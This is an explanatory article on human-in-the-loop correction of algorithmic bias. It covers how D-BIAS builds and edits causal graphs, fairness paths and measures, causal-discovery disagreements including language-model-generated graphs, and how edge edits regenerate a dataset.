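# Human-in-the-loop correction of algorithmic bias: editing causal graphs and datasets, the risk of injected bias, and accountability through logs

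## Background: biased data, causal graphs and the case for human judgement

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to treat people worse because of a characteristic, such as gender or race, that should have no bearing on the decision. It matters most where organisations rely on predictions to choose whom to hire, lend to, admit or release from custody. Most research on the problem looks for automatic remedies. In human-in-the-loop correction, a person instead inspects the data or the model, judges which influences are unfair, and changes them. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) describes a tool of this kind. The tool draws a diagram of how the columns of a dataset influence one another, the user deletes or weakens the arrows that look discriminatory, and the tool generates a corrected dataset for training other models.

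### How a model picks up bias

A hiring model is trained on a table of past applicants, with a column that records who got the job. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match that column as closely as possible. If the managers who made those decisions marked women down, the model will match the column better by doing the same, and nothing in the procedure separates the managers' good judgement from their prejudice. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) warn in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* that systems may amplify the bias in their training data as well as absorb it.

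Deleting the column for gender or race, which researchers call the sensitive attribute, usually fails to remove bias because other columns carry much of the same information. A home address is often enough to predict a person's race fairly accurately, as *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out, and a person's choice of words may reveal a good deal about their upbringing. A variable through which a sensitive attribute still affects the outcome is called a proxy.

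Proxies can keep a classifier biased even after the sensitive attribute is removed. Ghai and Mueller removed gender from 1994 US census data and trained a standard classifier on the rest to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The rate at which it wrongly placed people in the high-income class still differed between men and women by more than 22 percentage points. The data still included marital status and weekly working hours, and most of the men in it were married while most of the women were single.

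That figure is one of several common measures of unfairness. The simplest is the parity gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two groups that get the favourable outcome. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the parity gap is 15 points. Other measures compare the groups' error rates. A false positive is a favourable prediction for someone who does not merit it, such as a loan to a person who will default, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. If the lender refuses 30% of the women who would have repaid and 10% of the men who would have, the gap in false negative rates is 20 points.

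These measures can conflict. *The Fairness Field Guide* explains that when the true outcome is more common in one group than in the other, no realistic model can equalise all three of false positive rates, false negative rates and the share of favourable predictions that prove correct. Anyone who measures fairness therefore has to choose among them.

### The Berkeley admissions data

A gap between two groups also does not show how the gap arose. The standard illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Across the campus, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The gap was wider in the six largest departments, which admitted about 44% of men and 30% of women. Each department ran its own admissions, so Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, break the figures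 down by department.

| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six departments, and trailed by three or four points in the other two. The overall gap comes from which departments men and women applied to. Departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants, drew 1,385 of the 2,691 men but only 133 of the 1,835 women. Nearly all the women applied to the other four departments, which rejected most applicants. When Freedman and colleagues weighted the departments by size, using the same weights for both sexes, the admission rates were 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians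 call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

A raw comparison can also miss bias that is there. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) invent a system that decides which teachers to fire, and ask whether it is unfair to those who start the year with weak classes. Teachers face a 5.8% chance of dismissal whether their classes are weak or strong, but the chance is 25% for those with weak classes in rich neighbourhoods. Rich neighbourhoods have few weak classes, so these teachers have little effect on the average. The system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had weak classes, and about 4.4% if they all had strong ones.

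Both cases require a description of how the variables affect each other, which a causal graph provides. Its nodes are the variables in a dataset, and its arrows, called edges, show which variable influences which. The Berkeley graph has three nodes: gender, department and admission. An edge from gender straight to admission is a direct path, and would represent a committee that treated an applicant's gender as a reason to admit or refuse. The indirect path runs from gender to department and from department to admission. On the department figures, gender had little direct effect on admission, and that effect probably favoured women. The raw gap came through the choice of department.

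This does not settle whether the gap is fair. Chiappa and Gillam hold that the effect of gender through department choice is not unfair, presumably because the applicants chose their departments and the committees then treated them alike. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who published the original analysis in 1975, also largely cleared the committees, but they thought that schooling and socialisation had already steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. The data do not rule out worse explanations. Some departments may have had a reputation for treating women badly, or may have advertised in a way that put women off. If so, the same two edges, with the same numbers, would represent discrimination.

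In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer over an indirect path with the same structure. The company required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs. Race affected who had a diploma, and the diploma affected who got the job. The Court found that business necessity did not justify the requirement.

A single graph often contains both kinds of path. In a hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, gender affects education and education affects hiring, which they accept as legitimate. Gender also affects hobbies, and an employer who favours applicants with mechanical hobbies is using a proxy for gender. A single figure for the whole indirect effect would combine the two, so they measure the effect along each path separately and leave an expert on the case to judge whether each is fair. Ghai and Mueller take a similar approach, treating a direct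 path from the sensitive attribute to the outcome as always unfair and letting the user judge the indirect ones.

### Putting numbers on the paths

To work out how much of a gap each path carries, a tool needs a weight for every edge. D-BIAS models each numerical variable as a weighted sum of its parents, the variables with an edge leading into it:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the parents of y, each β is the weight of the edge from the corresponding parent, and ε is a constant. In a linear model like this one, the effect along a path is the product of its edge weights, and the total effect of one variable on another is the sum of these products over all directed paths from the first to the second.

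Take a graph with gender, a hiring score as the outcome, and one mediator, meaning a variable that lies between the two on a path, as department did at Berkeley. Code women as 0 and men as 1. The edge from gender to the outcome has weight 0.2, the edge from gender to the mediator 0.5, and the edge from the mediator to the outcome 0.4. Going from 0 to 1 on gender raises the mediator by 0.5. Each unit of the mediator adds 0.4 to the score, so the indirect path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and

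total effect = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

If nothing else connects gender with the score, men score 0.4 higher than women on average, with 0.2 coming from the direct path and 0.2 from the indirect path. Deleting the gender column leaves the indirect 0.2 in place, because the mediator is still in the table. A model refitted without gender will even give the mediator a weight somewhat above 0.4, because the mediator partly stands in for the missing column.

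The amount of bias to remove depends on the editor's judgement of the mediator, which can't be read from the weights. If the mediator is a skill that the job needs and the editor accepts the path through it, the unfair effect is 0.2. If the editor regards the mediator as a pretext, the same data give an unfair effect of 0.4.

Chiappa and Gillam work through a larger case with two mediators, M and L. The sensitive attribute A affects M, L and the outcome Y, and M also affects L. They declare the edges A → Y and A → M unfair and the edge A → L fair. Writing w for the weight of an edge, the unfair effect is

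w(A→Y) + w(A→M) × [w(M→Y) + w(M→L) × w(L→Y)].

They leave the path from A to L to Y out of the sum because they had judged it fair. They add that the edges out of M carry unfairness only because the edge into M is unfair, which matters to anyone about to delete edges. M itself may hold legitimate information about a person.

Multiplying along paths is exact only when the relationships are linear. For a categorical variable, such as hired or not hired, D-BIAS fits a logit model, which converts a weighted sum into probabilities along a curve, so the products indicate only roughly how large an effect is.

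### Why the verdict falls to a person

Software can apply a rule about which paths to remove, such as counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Under this rule, a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person's sensitive attribute been different. Any effect of the attribute is therefore unfair. Chiappa and Gillam reject the rule for cases like Berkeley, where it would count the path through department choice as unfair along with any direct bias. Whoever chooses the rule still makes a value judgement, but makes it in advance for every case.

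Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue from EU non-discrimination law that a fixed rule cannot settle what is fair. The law sets no general threshold for an illegal disparity. Courts decide case by case who the disadvantaged group is, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and what evidence to admit, and Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate and valuable. In their Berkeley example, women made up 32% of the people admitted to the six departments and 46% of those rejected. Adjusting for department changes these figures to 42% and 40%, which removes the disparity. They argue that whether this adjustment is reasonable, and therefore which pair of figures counts, depends on the context. They do not write about causal paths, but the same question in causal terms is whether to accept the path that runs through department.

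*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that normative assumptions often stay implicit both in fairness metrics and in the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice. Causal graphs help because someone has to mark each path as acceptable or unacceptable, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits causal language with making value judgements more explicit for this reason. Some judgements still remain implicit. For example, race and hiring may be linked because a third factor influences both. Causal definitions of fairness permit such a link because it is not an effect of race, whereas definitions of health disparities count links of this kind as disparities.

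Ghai and Mueller cite Wachter and colleagues for the premise that fairness depends on context, and conclude that a human expert should be in the loop. But Wachter and colleagues want courts to keep the decisive choices. They worry about developers and operators who set the thresholds themselves, without democratic legitimacy, and are free to pick whichever test suits them. A data scientist editing a causal graph is more like those developers than like a judge. The argument therefore gives a good reason to think that somebody must decide, but not much reason to think it should be the person using the tool.

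### Where a person can step in

A person can intervene at three points. The first is before any model exists, when they can edit the data or the causal graph behind it. D-BIAS works at this stage, which engineers call pre-processing, and the edit carries over to every model later trained on the corrected dataset.

Developers can edit the model without changing the dataset. They can change the training objective to reduce discrimination, even if that makes the model somewhat less accurate. They can also list the unfair edges in the causal graph and have the model predict as though everyone had the same value of the sensitive attribute along those edges, which is roughly Chiappa and Gillam's method.

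The person can instead wait for the output and override individual decisions, as when a loan officer approves an applicant the software recommended refusing. The officer considers one applicant and changes one result, whereas someone who deletes an edge from a causal graph may alter thousands of rows without looking at any of them.

Ghai and Mueller call the involvement of a human "a double edged sword". The person supplies knowledge that the dataset lacks, and others can trust that person and hold them responsible. But the same person may also add prejudice to the data, knowingly or not. In their demonstration of misuse, the income gap between men and women roughly doubled. They concede that the inherent biases of the person operating the tool "cannot be avoided".

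## Drawing and correcting the causal graph

An editor can delete an unfair path only if the causal graph contains it, and an edge that points the wrong way can hide a real path or create a false one. D-BIAS therefore drafts a graph from the data, and the editor can correct the graph in a refining stage before starting to remove bias.

### The first draft

The draft graph comes from the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm starts with an undirected edge between every pair of variables, then removes the edge between any two that are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. It tests for independence first across the whole table, then with other variables held fixed. Suppose education affects income only through occupation. Education and income will be linked across the table, but not among people in the same occupation,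 so the algorithm removes the edge between them and keeps the edges that connect each to occupation.

Each test needs a threshold, and changing it can change the graph. Ghai and Mueller set it at p = 0.01, so an edge stays in the graph only if chance alone would produce a link that strong less than 1% of the time. They suggest 0.05 or 0.10 for smaller datasets.

Directing the edges is harder, because a correlation between two variables doesn't show which one causes the other. The algorithm relies mainly on finding colliders, which are variables that two edges point into. Suppose a college admits people who are either gifted or rich, and the two traits are unrelated in the population. Among admitted students the traits will be linked, since a student who isn't gifted is probably rich. When two variables are independent overall but become linked once a third is held fixed, both edges must point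 into the third. Further rules direct an edge when the opposite direction would create a loop or an extra collider. D-BIAS draws the remaining undirected edges in orange and leaves the editor to direct them.

The algorithm also assumes that the table includes every common cause of the variables in it. Ghai and Mueller ran it on 4,000 invented job candidates, for whom they had written the true graph. It recovered the edges from work experience to getting the job and from SAT score to college rank. It linked age with work experience but could not determine the edge's direction. It also wrongly linked SAT score with grade point average, probably because scholastic aptitude affected both and they had deliberately left aptitude out of the table.

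### The editor's corrections

In the refining stage the editor can direct, reverse, add or delete edges. After each change D-BIAS shows how a fit score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), has moved. In its usual form the score is

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L),

where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n is the number of rows, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the data. Lower is better. The first term is a charge for complexity: with 3,000 rows, each extra weight costs about 8 points, so a new edge has to improve the fit by more than that. A green bar means that the score fell, and a red one that it rose.

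Ghai and Mueller demonstrate this stage on 3,000 rows of the Adult income data, taken from the 1994 census. The PC algorithm left seven edges undirected. Ghai and Mueller directed these from their own knowledge, for example from education to income and from education to weekly hours, and each time a green bar showed that the score had improved. These improvements are weaker evidence for the chosen directions than they seem, because D-BIAS gives an undirected edge no weight, so directing it either way adds the link to the fitted model. The score would probably have improved for an edge from income to education too.

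Two of the directed edges looked wrong to Ghai and Mueller, one from capital gains to education and the other from marital status to gender. They reversed the second because a cause has to come before its effect, and a person's sex is determined before they marry. They also reversed the first. The change to the marital status edge mattered a great deal for the audit. Two of the four paths from gender to income in the refined graph begin with the edge from gender to marital status, and neither would exist if that edge had kept its original direction.

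Time order rules out marriage as a cause of gender, but it doesn't prove that gender causes marital status. The two may be linked only because of sampling bias, which is how Ghai and Mueller themselves later explain the link. If they are right, the correct graph has no edge between the two variables.

Ghai and Mueller did remove such edges from the graph for the COMPAS data, a table of 6,150 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, which researchers use to predict who will reoffend within two years. The PC algorithm had linked age to race and gender to race. The white defendants in the sample were older on average than the Black defendants, which was enough to produce the first edge. They attributed both edges to sampling and deleted them during the refining stage. Deleting an edge at this stage changes only the graph, whereas deleting it in the debiasing stage would have made the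 tool generate new values and distort the data, which they wanted to avoid.

The fit score, BIC, is little help with corrections like these. It measures agreement with the COMPAS sample, which does contain the age difference, so it cannot support a correction based on the claim that the sample is misleading. The editor has to justify the deletion from knowledge of the world alone.

### Graphs that fit the data equally well

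Some corrections to a causal graph can't be checked even with a perfect sample of unlimited size. Suppose S is a sensitive attribute, Y is an outcome and M is a third variable. In the graph S → M → Y, S affects Y through the mediator M. In the graph S ← M → Y, S has no effect on Y, and the two are linked only because M causes both. In both graphs, S and Y are dependent overall but independent once M is held fixed, so the PC algorithm removes the edge between S and Y but can't determine the direction of the two remaining edges.

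BIC cannot separate the graphs either if the model is linear and Gaussian, meaning that whatever a variable's parents leave unexplained is normally distributed noise. The first graph breaks the joint probability of the three variables into the factors on the left, and the second into those on the right:

p(S) × p(M|S) × p(Y|M) = p(M) × p(S|M) × p(Y|M).

The two sides are equal because p(S) × p(M|S) and p(M) × p(S|M) both give the joint probability of S and M. Both graphs therefore have the same best fit. They also have the same complexity penalty, because each has two edge weights, three constants and three noise variances, so their scores are identical. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent.

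The two graphs can still have completely different implications for fairness. If all three variables are standardized and the two edges have weights of 0.5 and 0.4, S and Y have a correlation of 0.2 under both graphs. Under the first, raising S by one unit would raise Y by 0.2, and an editor who objects to that path can delete it. Under the second, changing S would not affect Y.

When both directions of an edge fit the data equally well, stronger assumptions can sometimes help choose between them. For instance, if the noise is not normally distributed, its shape may indicate which variable is the cause. Reversing an edge in D-BIAS can also change the score because the tool mixes linear and logit equations, but the change may only mean that one type of equation fits slightly better than the other.

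When the sensitive attribute is race or sex at birth, time order usually determines which graph is correct. Nothing later in a person's life can have caused the attribute, so if the link between S and M is causal at all, only the first graph is possible. Disability is harder because heavy work can disable someone, and a disability can keep someone out of heavy work. Religion and marital status raise the same difficulty. Time order may also leave the direction of other edges unclear, such as the one between occupation and weekly hours.

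Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, applies the problem to university admissions. In one graph gender affects the decision directly, while in another it affects only the choice of department, which in turn affects the decision. Both graphs can produce exactly the same records of applicants' gender, test scores and results, yet someone who accepts the path through department would call the first process discriminatory and the second fair. Recording the department would often help here, because an auditor could then compare men and women within each department.

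More columns do not always help. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proves that no test based on the data alone can determine in every case whether a predictor discriminates, even when everyone agrees which variables are a legitimate basis for it. The proof uses two artificial worlds, each with a sensitive attribute, an outcome and two features, X₁ and X₂. In the first world, X₁ affects the outcome, and the best possible predictor is X₁ itself. In the second, the sensitive attribute affects the outcome, the outcome affects X₂, and X₁ is the sum of the sensitive attribute and X₂. The best predictor again equals X₁, but it now uses the sensitive attribute directly. The columns have the same joint distribution in both worlds, yet if X₁ is a legitimate basis for decisions, the predictor is fair in the first and discriminatory in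 the second.

These two graphs are not Markov equivalent. The match depends on effects that balance exactly, a coincidence that the PC algorithm assumes does not occur. The proof therefore shows that no test always works, but not how often a test would fail on real data. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such coincidences are less unusual than they sound, because someone building a predictor can tune it until two influences cancel.

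### How far discovery methods disagree

With real tabular data, the choice of algorithm is a further source of disagreement. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three methods on the same columns of the Adult data: the PC algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI) and Greedy Equivalence Search (GES). FCI allows for hidden common causes and leaves an edge's direction open where there might be such a cause. GES adds edges as long as they improve a score such as BIC, then removes edges as long as their removal improves it.

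The PC graph had a direct edge from sex to salary and several indirect paths, through marital status, household relationship, type of employer and weekly hours. GES returned a much sparser graph, which kept the direct edge from sex but had no path from race to salary. FCI gave only one fully directed path from the attributes being examined, starting from marital status, and left the influence of sex, race and age unresolved. An auditor who had run only GES might have reported that race does not affect salary, when GES had only failed to find such a path in these columns.

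The same algorithm can also produce different graphs from the same data source. Ghai and Mueller's refined graph of the Adult data, which began as a PC graph, has four paths from gender to income, all indirect. The PC graph from Zanna and colleagues includes a direct path. Differences in the sample, the columns or the test settings could each explain this. Whether a path is direct matters to an editor who follows Ghai and Mueller's guidance, under which a direct path is always unfair and an indirect one may be fair.

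Disagreement between graphs doesn't show which is closer to the truth, so Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared four methods with a benchmark graph for 299 heart-failure patients. They drew up the benchmark with a clinical expert and the medical literature. In the table, precision is the share of a method's links that also appear in the benchmark, and recall is the share of the benchmark's 27 links that the method recovered. ICA-LiNGAM uses the shape of non-normal noise to infer the graph.

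| Method | Benchmark links found | Other links added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 | 64% | 26% |
| FCI | 7 | 4 | 64% | 26% |
| GES | 6 | 1 | 86% | 22% |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 | 3 | 77% | 37% |

The best method missed 17 of the 27 links, even under lenient scoring that ignored direction. The links a method returns are mostly correct, but the omissions matter to someone looking for discrimination, because a missing link may be the one that carried the bias.

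Nagesh and colleagues then estimated how gender affects the risk of death under the benchmark graph and under the FCI graph. The direct effect changed from −6.9% to +3.2%, and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. These reversals are weak evidence, because the standard deviations under the benchmark graph exceeded 39%. The change in the variables' roles is firmer evidence. Gender affected survival through many of the clinical measurements under the benchmark, but under the FCI graph only ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out at each beat) still lay on a path from gender to death, and its contribution fell from 3.6% to 2.4%. All the others now counted as sources of spurious correlation, so an editor working from that graph would have had no path through them to judge. The benchmark also has weaknesses, since it rests on a single expert and contains loops, which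 none of the four methods allows.

### Language models as a source of graphs

Since the data leave so much undetermined, some researchers use a language model to supply the missing knowledge. They give it the names and descriptions of the variables, and it generates answers based on general knowledge from its training. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), whose group also produced the heart-failure study, tested this approach in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*. They prompted a model for several complete graphs, merged the best ones, and compared the result with two simpler methods, one that queries the model about each pair of variables separately and one that works outwards from one variable at a time.

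Their test case was a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 edges. On average over five runs, merging whole graphs gave the most accurate structure of the three methods. The fairness question was how sex affects the score on a cognitive test. In the reference graph, it does so only through brain volume, with an effect of −0.57. The merging method found the edge from brain volume to test score in every run but never found the edge from sex to brain volume. Missing one edge out of 19 barely lowers an accuracy figure, but this edge was part of the only path from sex to test score. In four of the five runs, sex had no edges at all, so the estimated effect was exactly zero.

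Much of the loss came from a step that instructed the model to remove weakly justified edges. The merged draft still had an edge leading out of sex in four runs, but in three of them the model then deleted every such edge. Asking about pairs of variables produced the opposite mistake, a false direct edge from sex to test score in four of five runs. Across all three methods, the conclusion about fairness was wrong in 12 of 15 runs. The model was GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. Algorithms that worked from 100 rows of data did no better overall. Three of the four found no path, and the fourth reached the right conclusion only because errors on nine separate routes cancelled out.

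Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, ran a similar test on artificial data modelled on the Adult table. They built in direct edges from sex and race to income, then added noise and a hidden common cause. The PC algorithm missed both direct edges. The two simpler ways of prompting a language model found both but added a false one from age to income. They also returned more than 60 edges, while the true graph had 28. The extra edges pushed their estimates of total bias closer to the correct figure, so the estimates looked accurate even though the graphs were wrong. Zanna and Sano's method, which combines the model's answers with statistical measures of association, found the two direct edges without the false one but missed more than half of the edges overall.

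A human editor might well have made the same mistake about age. Ghai and Mueller kept an edge from age to income in their own graph because it agreed with what they knew. That assumption is sensible in general but was false of this dataset. Both people and language models are likely to apply such assumptions when a dataset's variables are familiar.

*CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2024) leaves the decision about each edge to a person. Mueller, who co-authored D-BIAS, also worked on this tool. When the analyst picks two variables, the tool sends GPT-4 ten prompts. Five cover the first variable causing the second and five cover the reverse, with different combinations of higher and lower values. One claim, for example, is that a larger share of people in poor health causes lower life expectancy. GPT-4 rates each claim from 1 to 4, and a two-sided bar chart compares the ratings for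 the two directions. The analyst can read GPT-4's reasons and then edit the graph.

CausalChat also prompts GPT-4 for common causes and mediators that the table may lack, a gap that the PC algorithm assumes does not exist. For a supposed effect of poor access to healthy food on violent crime, GPT-4 included poverty and residential segregation among the possible common causes. But ten ratings from one model are not independent. Zanna and Sano warn that models trained on web text may assign edges according to stereotypes. In that case, all ten ratings could reflect the same prejudice and look like agreement.

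### Conclusions that hold in every plausible graph

Another response is to rely on what all the plausible graphs have in common instead of looking for the one true graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to counterfactual fairness, which treats any effect of the sensitive attribute as unfair. A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect. Zuo and colleagues take all the graphs that fit both the independences in the data and any causal directions the user already knows, and sort the variables into three groups. The attribute affects definite descendants in every graph, definite non-descendants in none, and possible descendants in only some.

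It is sometimes certain that the attribute S affects Y even when the edges next to S have no direction. Suppose S has undirected edges to A and B, there is no edge between A and B, and both have edges pointing to Y. The two edges at S cannot both point into it, because S would then be a collider and the independence tests would have detected that. At least one must point away from S, so S affects Y in every graph that fits.

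Knowing that nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute resolves far more. Zuo and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness is then achievable just as if the whole graph were known. In the earlier example, the data yield S – M – Y without directions, so M and Y are only possible descendants of S. If nothing causes S, the first edge must run from S to M, and the second must run from M to Y, since otherwise M would be a collider. This assumption is usually safe for race and sex at birth, so the auditor can avoid many of the guesses that an editor makes in the refining stage.

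The method requires a table that includes every common cause and whose rows were selected without bias. Ghai and Mueller ran into missing common causes and selection bias with the invented candidates and the COMPAS defendants. Kilbertus develops a partial remedy for hidden common causes by calculating how unfair a predictor could become as the influence of an unrecorded cause grows up to a chosen limit.

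Knowing what S affects is also less than an editor needs, because an editor who accepts some paths and rejects others has to know the route. Suppose S affects both M and L, and M and L are linked by an edge that the data cannot direct. The editor regards the effect of S on M as unfair and its effect on L as fair. Let the weights be 0.5 for S → M, 0.3 for S → L, 0.4 for M → L, 0.4 for M → Y and 0.5 for L → Y, with noise of variance 1 in M and L. The total effect of S on Y is 0.45, and the part that starts with the unfair edge is

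0.5 × (0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.30.

Reversing the edge between M and L and refitting the weights produces a graph that fits the data exactly as well and has the same total effect. But the weight of S → M falls to about 0.33, and the unfair part falls to 0.33 × 0.4, or about 0.13. Both M and L are definite descendants of S in either graph, so the sorting by Zuo and colleagues does not show that the amount of bias to remove has more than halved.

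Zanna and colleagues compared three causal graphs of the Adult data and found no path from sex or race that was fully directed in all three. An editor who deleted only paths that appear in every plausible graph would therefore delete none that start from sex or race. Zanna and colleagues do not recommend this rule. They propose that auditors use a form called a Causal Card to record how far each finding depends on the choice of graph, then choose a response according to the stakes. Where the possible harm is serious discrimination, they regard uncertainty as a potential reason for extra precaution rather than for leaving the data alone.

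## How editing an edge changes the dataset

Once the editor accepts the graph and switches to the debiasing stage, D-BIAS generates a new version of the dataset after each edit, with the same columns and number of rows as the original. To stay close to the original data, the tool replaces values only in columns that the edit could affect.

### From an edit to a new table

Ghai and Mueller explain the procedure with a graph of five variables. The sensitive attribute s affects b and c. The outcome y depends on b, on c, and on a further variable a that has no link to s. The editor deletes the edge from s to b and weakens the edge from s to c. Their Algorithm 1 then takes four steps:

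1. If the editor has added any edges, the tool refits the equation of each variable that a new edge points into. This updates the weights of all the edges into that variable. Here the editor added none.
2. The tool lists every variable that an edited edge points into, along with everything downstream of it. Here the list is b, c and y.
3. It works through the graph in causal order, so that parents come before their children. It copies s and a from the original table, simulates b and c, and then simulates y from a and the new b and c.
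4. It rescales each simulated column to bring it close to its original distribution.

Ghai and Mueller deleted the edges from gender to marital status, work class and weekly hours in the Adult data. The tool therefore had to simulate those three columns and income, which is downstream of them. Every row kept its original gender.

When a user deletes an edge, D-BIAS keeps the old weights for the remaining parents instead of refitting the model, so those parents don't take over the removed influence. If someone refits a model without gender, by contrast, a mediator partly takes over gender's influence. An added edge gets its weight from the data, so it has almost no effect if the two variables are unrelated once the other parents are held fixed.

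### The formula for a simulated value

The tool computes each simulated value with Equation 2 of the D-BIAS paper, where each sum runs over the parents of y:

y = Σ αᵢβᵢxᵢ + ε + Σ (1 − αᵢ)βᵢrᵢ

The first sum is the usual prediction from the parents' values xᵢ and edge weights βᵢ, with each weight multiplied by a scaling factor αᵢ. The editor sets this factor with a slider that runs from −100% to +100%. Leaving the slider at zero gives α = 1. Weakening an edge by 35% gives 0.65, deleting it gives 0, and strengthening it by 100% gives 2. The constant ε is the intercept from the last time the tool fitted the equation.

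The last sum replaces the influence the editor removed. Each rᵢ is a random draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the parent xᵢ. When the editor deletes the edge from gender to a test score, the formula uses a random number in place of each person's gender. Without this term, a variable whose only parent was gender would equal the intercept in every row.

Two properties follow from the formula when the parents are numeric and independent of each other. Write μᵢ and σᵢ² for the mean and variance of parent i. The mean of y is

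Σ αᵢβᵢμᵢ + ε + Σ (1 − αᵢ)βᵢμᵢ = Σ βᵢμᵢ + ε.

The scaling factors cancel, so the mean stays the same wherever the editor puts the slider. The covariance of y with a particular parent xⱼ is

αⱼβⱼσⱼ²,

because neither the random draws nor the other parents are related to xⱼ. With α = 1 this is βⱼσⱼ², so the edit multiplies the covariance by α.

The correlation changes slightly differently from the covariance because the variance of y also changes. Each parent and its random replacement together contribute (α² + (1 − α)²)β²σ² to that variance. Suppose y has a variance of 1, with 0.1 from the sensitive parent and 0.9 from another parent. The correlation with the sensitive parent starts at √0.1, or about 0.32. At α = 0.5, the covariance halves and the variance of y falls to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the correlation is about 0.16. Deleting the edge reduces the correlation to zero and returns the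 variance to 1.

*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, Ghai's (2023) doctoral dissertation, gives a later version of the formula that differs only in using a single random draw r from the distribution of y instead of one from each parent's distribution. If every column is standardized, the worked example comes out the same. Otherwise, the amount of noise depends on the units. Suppose salaries have a standard deviation of $20,000 and men earn $5,000 more than women. Deleting the edge from gender would multiply 5,000 by a draw with a standard deviation of 20,000, and the noise would far exceed every other influence on salary. The derivations here use the 2022 version because it avoids this problem.

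### Rescaling

For a numeric column, the tool shifts and rescales the simulated values to match the original mean and standard deviation. This leaves correlations unchanged but doesn't restore the shape of the distribution, so a column with a long tail, such as capital gains, may lose much of that tail.

For categorical columns, the model gives each row a probability for every label, and the tool picks the most likely one. This can change how many rows have each label, for example by giving jobs to too many people or too few. The tool therefore scales the probabilities in small steps to bring the label counts closer to the original ones. It stops when the match gets worse, or after about 50 rounds.

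In Ghai and Mueller's invented hiring data, the original table had 934 computer science majors, 135 women and 799 men. After they deleted the edge from gender to major, the new table had 389 women and 545 men in computer science. The total was still 934, but at least 254 men who had studied computer science in the original table had a different major in the new one. The corrected rows may be suitable for training a model, but they no longer describe the people they started from, so an employer should not use them to make decisions about those people.

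### The variation that the formula leaves out

A column's parents rarely explain all of its variation. Two people of the same gender and education may work different hours for reasons the table doesn't record. In a regression, these differences go into the residual, the gap between a person's actual value and the predicted one. Equation 2 has no residual, since ε is a constant. A simulated column should therefore follow its remaining parents more closely than the original column did.

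This is derived from the published formula, and the working tool may behave differently. Ghai and Mueller's project page has the paper and a video but no code that would show how the tool behaves.

If the formula is complete, leaving out the residual can change the data more than the edit does. Suppose the two parents in the worked example explain only a quarter of the variance of y, still in the ratio of 1 to 9. The sensitive parent then explains 0.025 of the variance, and its correlation with y in the original data is √0.025, or about 0.16. Simulation discards the unexplained three quarters, and rescaling stretches what remains back to the original spread. The table compares this case with the earlier one, in which the parents explained all of the variance.

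| Slider | α | Correlation if parents explain all the variance | Correlation if parents explain a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moved (original data) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| −5% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −50% | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| −75% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the parents explain only a quarter of the variance, weakening the edge by 5% nearly doubles the correlation that the editor meant to reduce. The editor has to move the slider slightly past halfway before the correlation drops below its original value. Deleting the edge reduces the correlation in both cases.

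Ghai and Mueller also warn that simulating each column adds a modelling error, which is usually small but can outweigh a minor edit such as weakening an edge by 5%. Under the published formula, the error depends on how well the parents predict the column. In social data they often predict it badly, so the error may not be small.

Categorical columns have a similar problem because the tool always picks the most likely label. Suppose 40% of trained applicants got the job and 20% of untrained ones did, and training is the job column's only parent. Refusal is the more likely label for both groups, so at first nobody gets the job. As the tool scales up the probability of getting it, all the trained applicants switch to getting the job at once, before any of the untrained ones do. The simulated column can therefore show no link between training and jobs or a perfect one, but not the moderate link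 in the original. The jump is less abrupt with more parents, or with random draws for an edited edge.

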